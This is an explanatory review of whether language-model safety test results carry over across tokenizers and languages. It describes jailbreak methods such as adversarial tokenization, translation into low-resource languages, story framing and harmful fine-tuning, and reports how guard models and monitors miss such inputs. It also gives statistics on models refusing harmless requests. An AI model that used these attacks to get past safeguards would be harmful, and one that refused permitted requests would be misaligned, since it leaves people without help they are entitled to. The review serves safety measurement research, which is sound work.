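# Do AI safety evaluations carry over between models that read their input differently?

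## What can carry over from one model's safety test to another's

A safety evaluation of a language model tests whether the model will produce harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon or a message written to defraud someone. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers run them afterwards. Nobody can test every model in every language and through every input channel, so people often treat a result from one model as evidence about another, or a result in typed English as evidence about spoken requests or requests in Swahili. But models differ in how they turn text, images and sound into the numbers they compute on. A request's input representation is the form in which it reaches a model's layers, and the same sentence can have quite different input representations in two models that both seem to understand it well.

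### From request to response

Before a language model processes text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The same string can be cut in different ways, but a tokenizer normally produces only one sequence for it, called the canonical tokenization. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design, a tokenizer and a training lineage. Different families use different tokenizers, so a sentence that is nine tokens for one model may be fourteen for another. Images and audio usually go through an extra network instead, which cuts the image into patches, or the sound into short stretches, and converts each piece into a list of numbers that the language model can process alongside text.

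After that, the steps are much the same across models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe them in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* for the transformer, the design behind most current models. Each token starts as a vector, and a stack of layers updates it. Each layer draws on the token itself and all the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until it picks a stop token. The choice usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so a model may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

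Deeper layers hold more abstract features than early ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model, where the first layers might detect edges and later ones faces. Much of the hope that safety results carry over depends on this. If two models form similar abstract features within a few layers, the differences in how they read their input may hardly matter.

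### Safety training and jailbreaks

The case against that hope starts with how models learn to refuse. In pre-training, a model learns from large amounts of text, and often images and audio, and gains broad abilities in many languages and formats. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training by showing it example answers, rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer, and training it to refuse harmful requests. Most also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and teach the model to withstand them. This method needs specific examples of failure, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so it works best against attacks that somebody has already thought of.

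A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks put the request in a story, while others translate it or write it in a code. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that translation might work because models learn their languages in pre-training, whereas the safety training of the time concentrated on English. A model can then understand a request in a form in which it has never properly learned to refuse. The same explanation would apply to any input representation that safety training had neglected.

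### How a safety test is built

The smallest unit of a test is the item, which is a test prompt and its scoring rule. A tester also needs a sampling rule, which sets how many responses to draw and at what settings, and a judge, which decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Testers usually summarize the results as the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the judge scores as answered harmfully.

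Four benchmarks recur in this literature. AdvBench has 520 requests written by a language model, 24 of which ask for bomb-making instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that pair text with an image, and includes a classifier that judges the responses. MultiJail (Deng and colleagues) has 315 English requests and native speakers' translations of them into nine other languages. StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*) pairs 313 requests that have checkable answers with a judge that grades how useful a response would be to an attacker.

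The sampling rule does more work than it appears to. Testers commonly count a request as a success for the attacker if any of K responses passes the judge. If each response has an independent chance p of passing, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, the chance of getting at least one in ninety tries is about 60%, even though the model is no less safe per try (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*). The same paper reports a test of Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, on 50 unaltered AdvBench requests. The stricter of the paper's judges counted no answers as harmful when each request was asked once, but at least one for half of the requests when each was asked a hundred times at an ordinary temperature. Unequal numbers of tries have distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova,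 Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for a rival. The study had used the best of 392 responses per request for its own attack and a single response for the rival.

Judges matter at least as much. The cheapest looks for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise rates how specific and how convincing the response is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

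score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

When Souly and colleagues compared judges with human raters on 1,361 responses, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their own judge by 0.01. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on a separate set of 400 human-labelled responses and found StrongREJECT right 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. Both did well, but all of Mu's data are in English, and weak judges make their worst errors when the form of the input changes. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Guarani, and tried them on three models. The success rate was 96.0% when scored by phrase matching and 2.7% when scored by a model following the StrongREJECT instructions. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses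 selected for scoring only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

### Five things that might transfer

The source model is the model on which someone obtained a result, and the target model is the model to which they apply it. A claim that a safety result "carries over" from source to target may be about the test items, the score, the ranking of models, a discovered attack, or an internal tool. These claims are logically separate, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

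Carrying over the items is the most modest kind of carry-over. It means only that the same prompts and scoring rules make a sensible test of the target model. Even this can fail. HarmBench's 110 image items can't be used on a model that takes only text. A request that breaks one developer's rules may be acceptable under another's, so Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of five providers and kept to categories that all five prohibit. An item can also run but no longer test caution. Deng and colleagues had to add a third label, "invalid", for irrelevant or incoherent replies to non-English requests. A model that gives many such replies will have a low rate of harmful answers, but that rate isn't evidence that its safety training worked.

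To carry over a score is to claim that the number itself holds for the target, and this asks a great deal, since the number depends on the judge as well as on the model. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected score, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

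In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second system those rates are 90% and 30%. The systems are equally safe, and their scores differ only because the judge makes different errors on their answers. Something similar has happened in practice. Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of answering safely that two judges often mistook for harm.

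Either a ranking or a score can carry over without the other, although one might expect a ranking to carry over whenever the scores do. The two invented cases below each involve two models that receive the same requests, first typed and then spoken. The figures are rates of harmful answers.

| Case | Model | Typed requests | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking survives, scores do not | A | 4% | 20% |
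| | B | 8% | 40% |
| Scores nearly survive, ranking does not | A | 5% | 5% |
| | B | 6% | 4% |

In the upper example, a regulator who relied on the typed scores would underestimate the danger of spoken input fivefold, but a customer who chose model A as the safer model would be right. In the lower example, the typed scores predict the spoken ones to within two points, but a customer who relied on them would pick the less safe model. A regulator setting a limit on harmful answers therefore needs the scores themselves to carry over, while a customer choosing between products needs only the ranking to carry over.

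Real data show both kinds of change, though less cleanly. On MultiJail's English requests, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time and GPT-4 0.95%. In the three languages with the least training data, the rates were 14.92% and 10.16%, so both rose more than tenfold and the order flipped. But the English rates amount to only two and three requests out of 315, a difference that seems too small to rank the two models. Nguyen and colleagues' results, again under the StrongREJECT criteria, are stronger evidence of a reversal. Vicuna-7B answered 24% of plain requests harmfully and Qwen3-8B none. When the same requests were placed inside a layered science-fiction story, the rates were 32% for Vicuna and 50% for Qwen3, or 16 and 25 requests out of 50. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance for any of their differences.

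Angell and colleagues say that a discovered attack transfers if its success on the source model implies success on the target. The two models need not fail at the same rate or score similarly on any benchmark, because one prompt that works on the target is enough to show that it has a weakness. An attack that fails to transfer shows only that this attack failed, and the next one may well succeed.

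Internal tools work on activations instead of prompts. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from the activations, such as whether the request is harmful. Many of these tools use a refusal direction, which is the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests and governs refusal. Internal tools are harder to transfer than the other four kinds in one respect, because two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions. Even when the numbers match, the hundredth coordinate in one model may have nothing to do with the hundredth in the other. Researchers may be able to transfer the tool itself through a mapping between the two spaces, or they may only be able to reuse the method for making a new one. If a single model accepts both text and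 images, the same vector has the right number of dimensions for both, but researchers still have to test whether a harmful image moves the activations along the same direction as a harmful sentence.

### Two readings of "should"

The question of whether safety evaluations should carry over between models is ambiguous. It may mean whether, given what is known about two models, we can reasonably expect a result from one to hold for the other. Experiments can settle that question, and the answer could be yes for attacks but no for scores, or yes only within a model family.

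The word can also express a norm, that people who build test suites should design them so that results transfer. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure them accurately. Meeting this condition takes deliberate work. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone could shift success rates by up to 30%, so they fixed it at 512 tokens for every model. Even this rule is not neutral between tokenizers, because 512 tokens hold more text in one model than in another.

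Even if safety scores don't carry over between models by default, that doesn't settle whether tests should be designed so that they do. A regulator who must compare many systems would have all the more reason to want a suite built for comparison. A tester looking for the worst thing a particular model will do has much less use for such a suite, and may do better with attacks that fit only that model. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of testing from their criticism because it is meant to produce an example of failure, not a measurement.

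## How tokenizers change what a safety test puts to a model

A tester writes a test item as a string, but models from different families process it as different token sequences. Someone who can send tokens directly to a model can also send sequences that its tokenizer would never produce, and models refuse harmful requests encoded this way less reliably.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts a word

Most current models use a method called byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer's software splits a large body of text into bytes, the units in which computers store text (an English letter takes one byte). It joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token and adds this token to the vocabulary. It repeats this step, counting each new token as a unit, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To cut up a new text, the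 tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, called its canonical tokenization.

Take the word "kitten" and an invented tokenizer that has learned only four merges.

| Merge | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | k-i-t-t-e-n |
| e + n | k-i-t-t-en |
| i + t | k-it-t-en |
| t + en | k-it-ten |
| k + it | kit-ten |

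A second developer using different text might get the merges t + t, e + n, tt + en and k + i. That tokenizer splits "kitten" into ki-tten, which shares no tokens with kit-ten.

Tokenizers differ a great deal outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) measured how finely different model families split text. In nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, Qwen's tokenizer split words almost into single characters, while Gemma's left pieces large enough to split further. Qwen therefore receives a Tamil test item nearly character by character, while Gemma receives it in larger pieces.

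A single vocabulary also allows the same string to be split in many ways. The first invented tokenizer has tokens for single letters, "en" and "it", so its vocabulary can spell the first half of "kitten" in three ways (kit, k-it, k-i-t) and the second half in three (ten, t-en, t-e-n). That makes nine valid tokenizations. The tokenizer only ever produces one of them, and the other eight are called non-canonical. Each further word multiplies the number, so a string of ten such words has 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, valid tokenizations. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives a real example from Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits "penguin" into p-enguin although peng-uin is also valid.

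### Meaning survives unusual tokens better than refusal does

Geh and colleagues found that small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 lost accuracy only gradually as the tokenization of a question moved further from the canonical one, even though models are trained almost entirely on canonical sequences. They tested the models on fifteen multiple-choice questions, sampled 128 tokenizations at each of several distances from the canonical one, and counted a model as correct when it gave the right answer the highest probability.

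Fifteen questions are weak evidence alone, but Zheng and colleagues found much the same on twenty benchmarks. With random tokenizations, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo 2-7B 73.1%. Llama could repeat an oddly tokenized word 92% of the time, but it was little better than chance (55.8%) at distinguishing such a word from a real misspelling. The model apparently treats the request as badly typed but readable. Tests in English may overstate the models' robustness, however. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found average losses of about 24% for Llama 3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma 3-12B. On the benchmark where they compared only sequences of nearly equal length, most of the loss remained, so longer input can't be the only cause.

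Geh and colleagues then tested refusal, using harmful requests from AdvBench and two other collections. They left every character of the text unchanged and used software to pick tokenizations likely to make each model comply. They sampled 32 responses per attack and graded them with the StrongREJECT judge. The table gives the average scores, first for canonical tokens and then for adversarially chosen ones.

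| Collection | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.015 → 0.214 |
| Malicious | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.036 → 0.238 |
| Masterkey | 0.272 → 0.451 | 0.219 → 0.290 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

Every score rose, and those on AdvBench rose seven- to fourteenfold. These are averages of a graded score, so 0.275 doesn't mean that 27.5% of requests succeeded. Adversarial tokenization isn't always the strongest attack. On AdvBench, attacks that add to or reword the text reached 0.429 on Gemma 2 and 0.447 on OLMo 2, although none of the three that Geh and colleagues tried got past 0.073 on Llama 3. But adversarial tokenization leaves the string unchanged, so a tester who had recorded only the string could not explain the difference in scores. The ranking also changed, with OLMo 2 scoring lowest on AdvBench with canonical tokens and Gemma 2 scoring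 lowest with adversarial ones.

Guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen requests, have the same weakness. Llama Guard shares Llama 3's tokenizer, so Geh and colleagues could test it with the same token sequences they had chosen against Llama 3. It let through 3.3% of AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.2% in the adversarial form. For ShieldGemma, which shares Gemma 2's tokenizer, the rate rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but missing more than half of the requests in canonical form is a larger problem than the increase.

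### Why safety training leaves the gap

Geh and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in scale between the two training stages. Pre-training covers so much text that the model learns to associate a word's meaning with many of its tokenizations. Safety training uses far less data and lowers the probability of harmful answers mainly for canonical sequences. This is the same mismatch that Deng and colleagues suspected behind translated requests, but within a single language.

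This is plausible, but Zheng and colleagues' results complicate it. They found that models fresh from pre-training recognize oddly tokenized words but reply with garbled text. Models learn to reply fluently during instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that uses example requests and answers, and those examples are canonical too. So training on canonical tokens can teach a behaviour that carries over to other tokens. If fluency carries over better than refusal, canonical training data can't be the whole explanation. Refusal might also carry over less well because safety examples are a small share of the training data, or it may be a more fragile behaviour.

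An obvious remedy is to train on varied tokenizations. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Llama model with one billion parameters, using puzzles about the letters in words. Random tokenizations cut the model's accuracy by 29.8% after canonical training, but hardly changed it after enough training on varied tokenizations. Ghosh and Jyothi got less encouraging results when they trained Qwen3-8B on up to thirty versions of each English example from a science test. The model's accuracy on random tokenizations rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its accuracy on canonical ones rose from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the gap did not close. Neither team measured refusals, so whether the remedy works for safety remains open.

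### Who can exploit it

The attack requires control of the token sequence. Someone typing into a chat window controls only the text, which the service's tokenizer turns into canonical tokens. Geh and colleagues' method also needs the model's output probabilities, which many closed services restrict. As a defense, a service that accepts tokens can decode them and tokenize the text again, but this may lose information because some vocabularies have more than one token for the same string (Gemma 2 has 8,381 such pairs).

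That leaves people who run a downloadable model themselves, and they have stronger options than adversarial tokenization, such as fine-tuning. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 7% to about 95%. Adversarial tokenization probably adds little to what these people can already do, but it matters more as evidence of what safety training fails to cover.

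Unusual token sequences can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes remove tokens from a finished model's vocabulary or replace its tokenizer, to save computation or to serve another language better. The modified model then receives ordinary text as token sequences that the original rarely or never received, so the original's safety score is weak evidence about the modified model. Geh and colleagues tested harmful requests only in English, so it is unknown how much unusual token sequences reduce refusals in other languages.

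### Refusal tokens differ by family

Tokenizers matter at the output too, since a refusal is itself a sequence of tokens. Wang and colleagues looked for the tokens that safety training makes more likely. They had a safety-trained model answer harmful requests, and at each position t of the answer they compared its probability for every token v with that of the same model before post-training:

Δ_t(v) = p_safe(v) − p_base(v).

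They averaged this difference over positions and requests, and called the tokens with the highest averages safety tokens. When they raised the probability of the top fifty in Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to random tokens resulted in a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the top fifty raised the rate only to 41.5%. These tokens seem to be enough to produce a refusal, but the model often avoids a harmful answer without them.

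The top-ten lists overlap much more within a family than between families. Llama 3.1-8B shares eight of its ten tokens with Llama 3.2-1B, four with Gemma 2-9B and only two ("I" and "can") with Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues identified the tokens separately for each model, then used them to protect the model's refusals during fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. This worked in all three families, though not equally well. After fine-tuning on mathematics data, HarmBench success rates were 77% to 94.5% for the unprotected models and 0% to 29.5% for the protected ones. Wang and colleagues did not test a list borrowed from another model, so it is unknown how much less protection that would give.

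The lists differ partly because the models word their refusals differently. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) analyzed answers to 2,000 harmful prompts and found that Llama 3.1 often opened its refusals with "I can't", Qwen with "I'm sorry" and Mistral with "It's important to note". This would explain why the token "'t" ranks high for Llama and "'m" for Qwen.

Diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right, show a similar partial overlap. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) lists the top ten refusal tokens of two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The lists share four tokens, or six if "assist" is matched with "Assist" and "cannot" with "Cannot". The threshold for the total probability of refusal tokens also differs, at 0.00589 for LLaDA and 0.00221 for Dream. A safeguard that relies on such a list and threshold therefore needs new ones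 for each model.

### Moving a monitor's training labels

Labels for training a safety monitor may carry over better between tokenizers if developers attach them to text. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, a monitor that checks a response while the model is still writing it. To create each label, four language models each write four continuations of an unfinished response, a guard model scores how harmful each completed response is, and the sixteen scores are averaged. Because the label is attached to a stretch of text rather than a numbered token, a monitor with a different tokenizer can learn from it.

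Kavumba and colleagues made their labels for monitors built on Llama 3 and reused them for monitors built on Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, which combine the share of harmful texts a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last column gives the rate of false alarms on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

| Monitor | Labels | Requests (F1) | Responses (F1) | False alarms |
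|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | native | 86.4 | 80.2 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | transferred | 85.1 | 81.3 | 5.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | transferred | 85.8 | 80.1 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | transferred | 82.3 | 79.4 | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | transferred | 79.9 | 75.3 | 11.6% |

On responses, one transferred monitor beat the native one and two more came within a point of it. On requests, all four transferred monitors scored 0.6 to 6.5 points below it. The tokenizer may not be the cause, because the monitors also differ in size and underlying model, and the smallest did worst on both tasks. A monitor also judges a request only once it has the complete text, so there is no partial text to match between tokenizers. A fairer test would compare each transferred monitor with one of the same size and family trained on native labels.

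### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model reads the bytes of a text directly, without a learned vocabulary of word pieces. A given string has only one byte sequence in the standard encoding, so an attacker has no alternative tokenization to choose from. But *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bolmo family of byte-level models, in which a small network still groups the bytes into patches before the main network processes them. The researchers first trained this small network to imitate an ordinary tokenizer's boundaries, which it soon did with more than 99% accuracy.

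No one appears to have published tests of whether byte-level models refuse harmful requests. Bolmo's main tests cover subjects such as code, mathematics and spelling. The robustness section of *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) covers noisy text and character manipulation. The lack of safety tests has had little practical effect so far, because all leading models still used word-piece tokens when Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025. But work on byte-level models continues, for instance in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026).

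Bolmo would be an unusually good choice for a first safety test because Minixhofer and colleagues made it by converting existing Olmo models, with the original main network as the starting point. The conversion cost less than 1% of what pre-training usually does. Researchers could give a converted model and its original the same safety training and then the same requests, which would come close to isolating the effect of the input representation.

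### A string or a token sequence?

Whether a test item should be a string or a token sequence would hardly matter if models were what Ghosh and Jyothi call tokenization-invariant. If f is the model's output and t₁ and t₂ are any two tokenizations of the same string, the condition is

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂).

Geh and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a request can depend on how the same string is split into tokens, so the string alone does not determine what input a model receives in a safety test.

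A test item is better defined as a string of text than as a sequence of tokens, because a sequence from one vocabulary is meaningless in another and so can't be used to compare model families. Most people who misuse a hosted model will also do so by typing. But the model computes on tokens, and a tester needs the token sequence to reproduce a result exactly, so the string is the better definition only if testers also record the tokenizer and its version, along with the temperature and the number of tries. If items are defined as strings, writing a harmful request in a cipher creates a new item because the characters change, whereas encoding the same request in unusual tokens changes only the condition under which the item is tested.

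Testers need to include noncanonical tokenizations only for models whose tokens outsiders can control or whose tokenizer has been altered. Testing random tokenizations would estimate how much accidental changes weaken refusal, and testing adversarial ones would estimate how much an attacker could gain. Testers should report both results separately from the ordinary score, because a model tested on its worst tokenization would look less safe than an equally safe model tested only on its canonical one.

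## The same harmful request in different languages

Translating a request changes a model's input more than unusual tokenization does, since the characters change along with the tokens, but the meaning stays the same. The best-known evidence that models can answer translated requests they would refuse in English comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who translated harmful English requests and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) give the success rate of the translated requests as 79% for low-resource languages, which have little text for developers to train on, and below 15% for high-resource ones.

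Researchers offered two explanations. Deng and colleagues suggested that safety data was scarce outside English. The other explanation was weak language ability. If pre-training included very little Zulu, a model would represent a Zulu request poorly, and safety training would have little to build on. If safety data is the problem, models should understand translated requests, answer them competently, and become safer once developers add refusals in more languages. If language ability is the problem, models may not recognize the request as harmful, extra safety training should help little, and many answers should be too poor to help an attacker.

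### Plain translation since 2023

Plain translation now works less often on commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) machine-translated MultiJail's requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They kept the 47 with the best translations and sent them to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but with so few requests the effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant.

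The improvement may be smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili, taken from Deng and colleagues. That figure can't be for requests that were only translated, because ChatGPT averaged only 14.92% on those across Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages, including Kiswahili. It probably comes from the same paper's test of users who deliberately add a jailbreak.

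Attacks spread over a whole conversation still worked, with success rates of 52.7% to 83.6% in English and lower rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu. When native speakers corrected the machine translation and adapted to the model's replies, the rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu rose by about 12 points each. The English rate also rose, by 15 points, with no translation to correct, so much of the gain may come from having a person steer the conversation. Marx and Dunaiski, however, conclude that poor translation had weakened the attacks.

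### Separating a request's frame from its harmful terms

Larger tests are harder to run because models often refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid this by splitting each request into a frame and the few words that make it harmful. A language model replaces those words with labelled slots, then translates the frame, which is harmless by itself. For example, in a request for reasons not to hire members of some group, the group becomes a slot.

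The model then fills the slots in the target language to produce three versions of the request. The translated version uses generic harmful terms. The culturally localized version uses a local group, organization or event from a list compiled for that language. The harmless version uses innocent terms, so refusing it counts as over-refusal. In Swiss German, for example, the translated version of the hiring request names older people, and the localized version names asylum seekers. A second model checks the results at each stage.

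Neuwinger and colleagues applied this method to 200 HarmBench requests in 60 languages, with three wordings per language and up to five sets of terms per wording. That gave about 174,000 harmful prompts for each model, not counting the localized ones. The table shows attack success rates, and its last column shows the share of harmless requests each model refused.

| Model | Original English | English template | Translated | Localized | Harmless, refused |
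|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

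Olmo 3.1 gave no harmful answers to the original English requests, so a tester working only in English would have put it among the safest models. In translation, it had the highest rate of harmful answers of all eight models. Llama 3.3's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5's stayed under 1% throughout.

The English templates are a better baseline than the original requests, because the templates changed the harmful terms as well as the language. Against that baseline, Llama's rate fell by 2.7 points rather than 7.7, while Olmo's rose by almost as much as before. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran a second test in 44 languages, using 500 requests from the WildGuardMix collection, nearly all of which already contained some adversarial framing. Compared with the English templates, Olmo's rate again rose (from 4.1% to 10.7%) and Llama's again fell (from 11.9% to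 5.6%). But Gemma's rate, which had fallen on HarmBench, rose from 1.6% to 3.2%, so the direction of the change can depend on the kind of request as well as on the model.

The judge is another possible source of error. Neuwinger and colleagues rescored 5,000 responses with judges from a different model family. The new harmfulness labels agreed only moderately with the original ones, but mostly showed the same direction of effect. The responses came from Apertus-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, however, so this check doesn't cover the contrast between Olmo 3.1 and Llama 3.3.

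A low average also doesn't rule out success after many tries. Each HarmBench request had roughly 870 translated variants, and for 42% of the requests that Qwen3.5 refused in the original English, at least one variant got a harmful answer.

### Does translation change caution or judgment?

The results for individual languages suggest why Olmo and Llama moved in opposite directions. Each cell below shows the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests, followed by the rate of refusals of harmless ones.

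| Language | Olmo 3.1-32B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.2% / 11.7% | 8.0% / 0.7% |
| Spanish | 2.5% / 7.8% | 0.5% / 12.6% |
| Dutch | 6.6% / 3.9% | 0.4% / 27.8% |
| Hungarian | 21.9% / 0.5% | 1.2% / 8.6% |
| Japanese | 9.7% / 8.4% | 14.5% / 0.7% |
| Greek | 24.4% / 1.3% | 10.2% / 2.9% |
| Yoruba | 16.8% / 1.7% | 16.0% / 0.3% |

Among these languages, both models tend to answer more harmful requests in the ones where they refuse fewer harmless requests, although Olmo's results in Japanese fit this pattern poorly. English is one of the languages where Olmo refuses harmless requests most often and Llama refuses them least often. Translation may therefore change how readily a model refuses any request more than it changes how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, Llama's lower average partly reflects a greater tendency to refuse requests of all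 kinds, including ordinary questions from Dutch speakers.

The same concern applies to the models with the safest scores, which also refused many harmless requests. GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of them on HarmBench and 45.1% on WildGuardMix, and Apertus v1.5 refused 25.1% and 29.6%. Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% on HarmBench, but it refused 17.0% on WildGuardMix and 31.1% when the harmless HarmBench requests were put inside jailbreak wording. Some of these refusals may be reasonable, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

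Risk also did not consistently rise as training data became scarcer. Llama gave harmful answers more often in 15 of the 59 other languages than on the English templates. Those 15 included Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of training data. Olmo did worse in Greek than in Yoruba. Hungarian was one of Olmo's weakest languages and one of Llama's strongest, so a list of risky languages for one model may mislead someone testing the other. The older pattern persists in some models. GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 both had their highest rates in Zulu, at 3.1% and 1.2%, and Apertus v1.5 reached 15.5% in Yoruba, compared with an average of 1.9%.

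### Translation and cultural localization

Translation usually leaves a request's setting unchanged, so a Korean version of an American request may still be about an American institution. Localization replaces such details with local terms. In the main HarmBench results, every model except Apertus-8B gave fewer harmful answers to localized requests than to translated ones. But suitable local terms existed for only 27% of the templates, and the model that inserted them could also reword the request.

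Neuwinger and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison in twelve languages, changing only whether the terms in each request were local or generic. Apertus-8B gave harmful answers 13.1% of the time with local terms and 11.2% with generic ones, while Olmo 3.1 did so 13.3% and 14.0% of the time. The rates were similar, but of the requests that failed with at least one kind of term, fewer than half failed with both. Localization thus seems to add little to an estimate of how often a model fails, but it finds failures that translation alone would miss.

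Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, separated language from setting more fully. Their benchmark has 1,235 adversarial requests about national security and public safety, in English and Korean. For the 670 that refer to particular places or institutions, translators produced all four combinations of English or Korean text with an American or Korean setting. Three judge models answered up to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful content of each response. With y_i equal to 1 for a yes and w_i a weight from 1 to 3 for severity, the score for a response is

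score = 100 × Σ w_i y_i / Σ w_i,

and a refusal scores zero.

Across 14 models, average scores were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with a Korean setting than with an American one. This conflicts with the 2023 result, but the attacks may explain part of the difference. Testers had refined them against American models, and translation may have made wording that worked in English less effective. Lee and colleagues checked this by removing the jailbreaks and leaving plain requests of one or two sentences. The five closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, but the five general-purpose open models complied more, by 6.0 points. A test with jailbreaks developed in English would therefore have been misleading about how those open models handle plain requests in Korean.

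Greater caution seems to be part of the reason here too, because some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean. But it can't be the whole reason, because when Lee and colleagues counted only responses that were not refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful content in Korean.

### Low-resource languages and small models

The 2023 pattern is much clearer in small open models. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three of them on 385 AdvBench requests in 18 languages, and sorted the languages into four groups by the amount of training data. With ordinary translation, attacks on Llama 3.1-8B succeeded about 8% of the time in the group with the most data, over 70% in the two groups with the least, and 100% in Yoruba.

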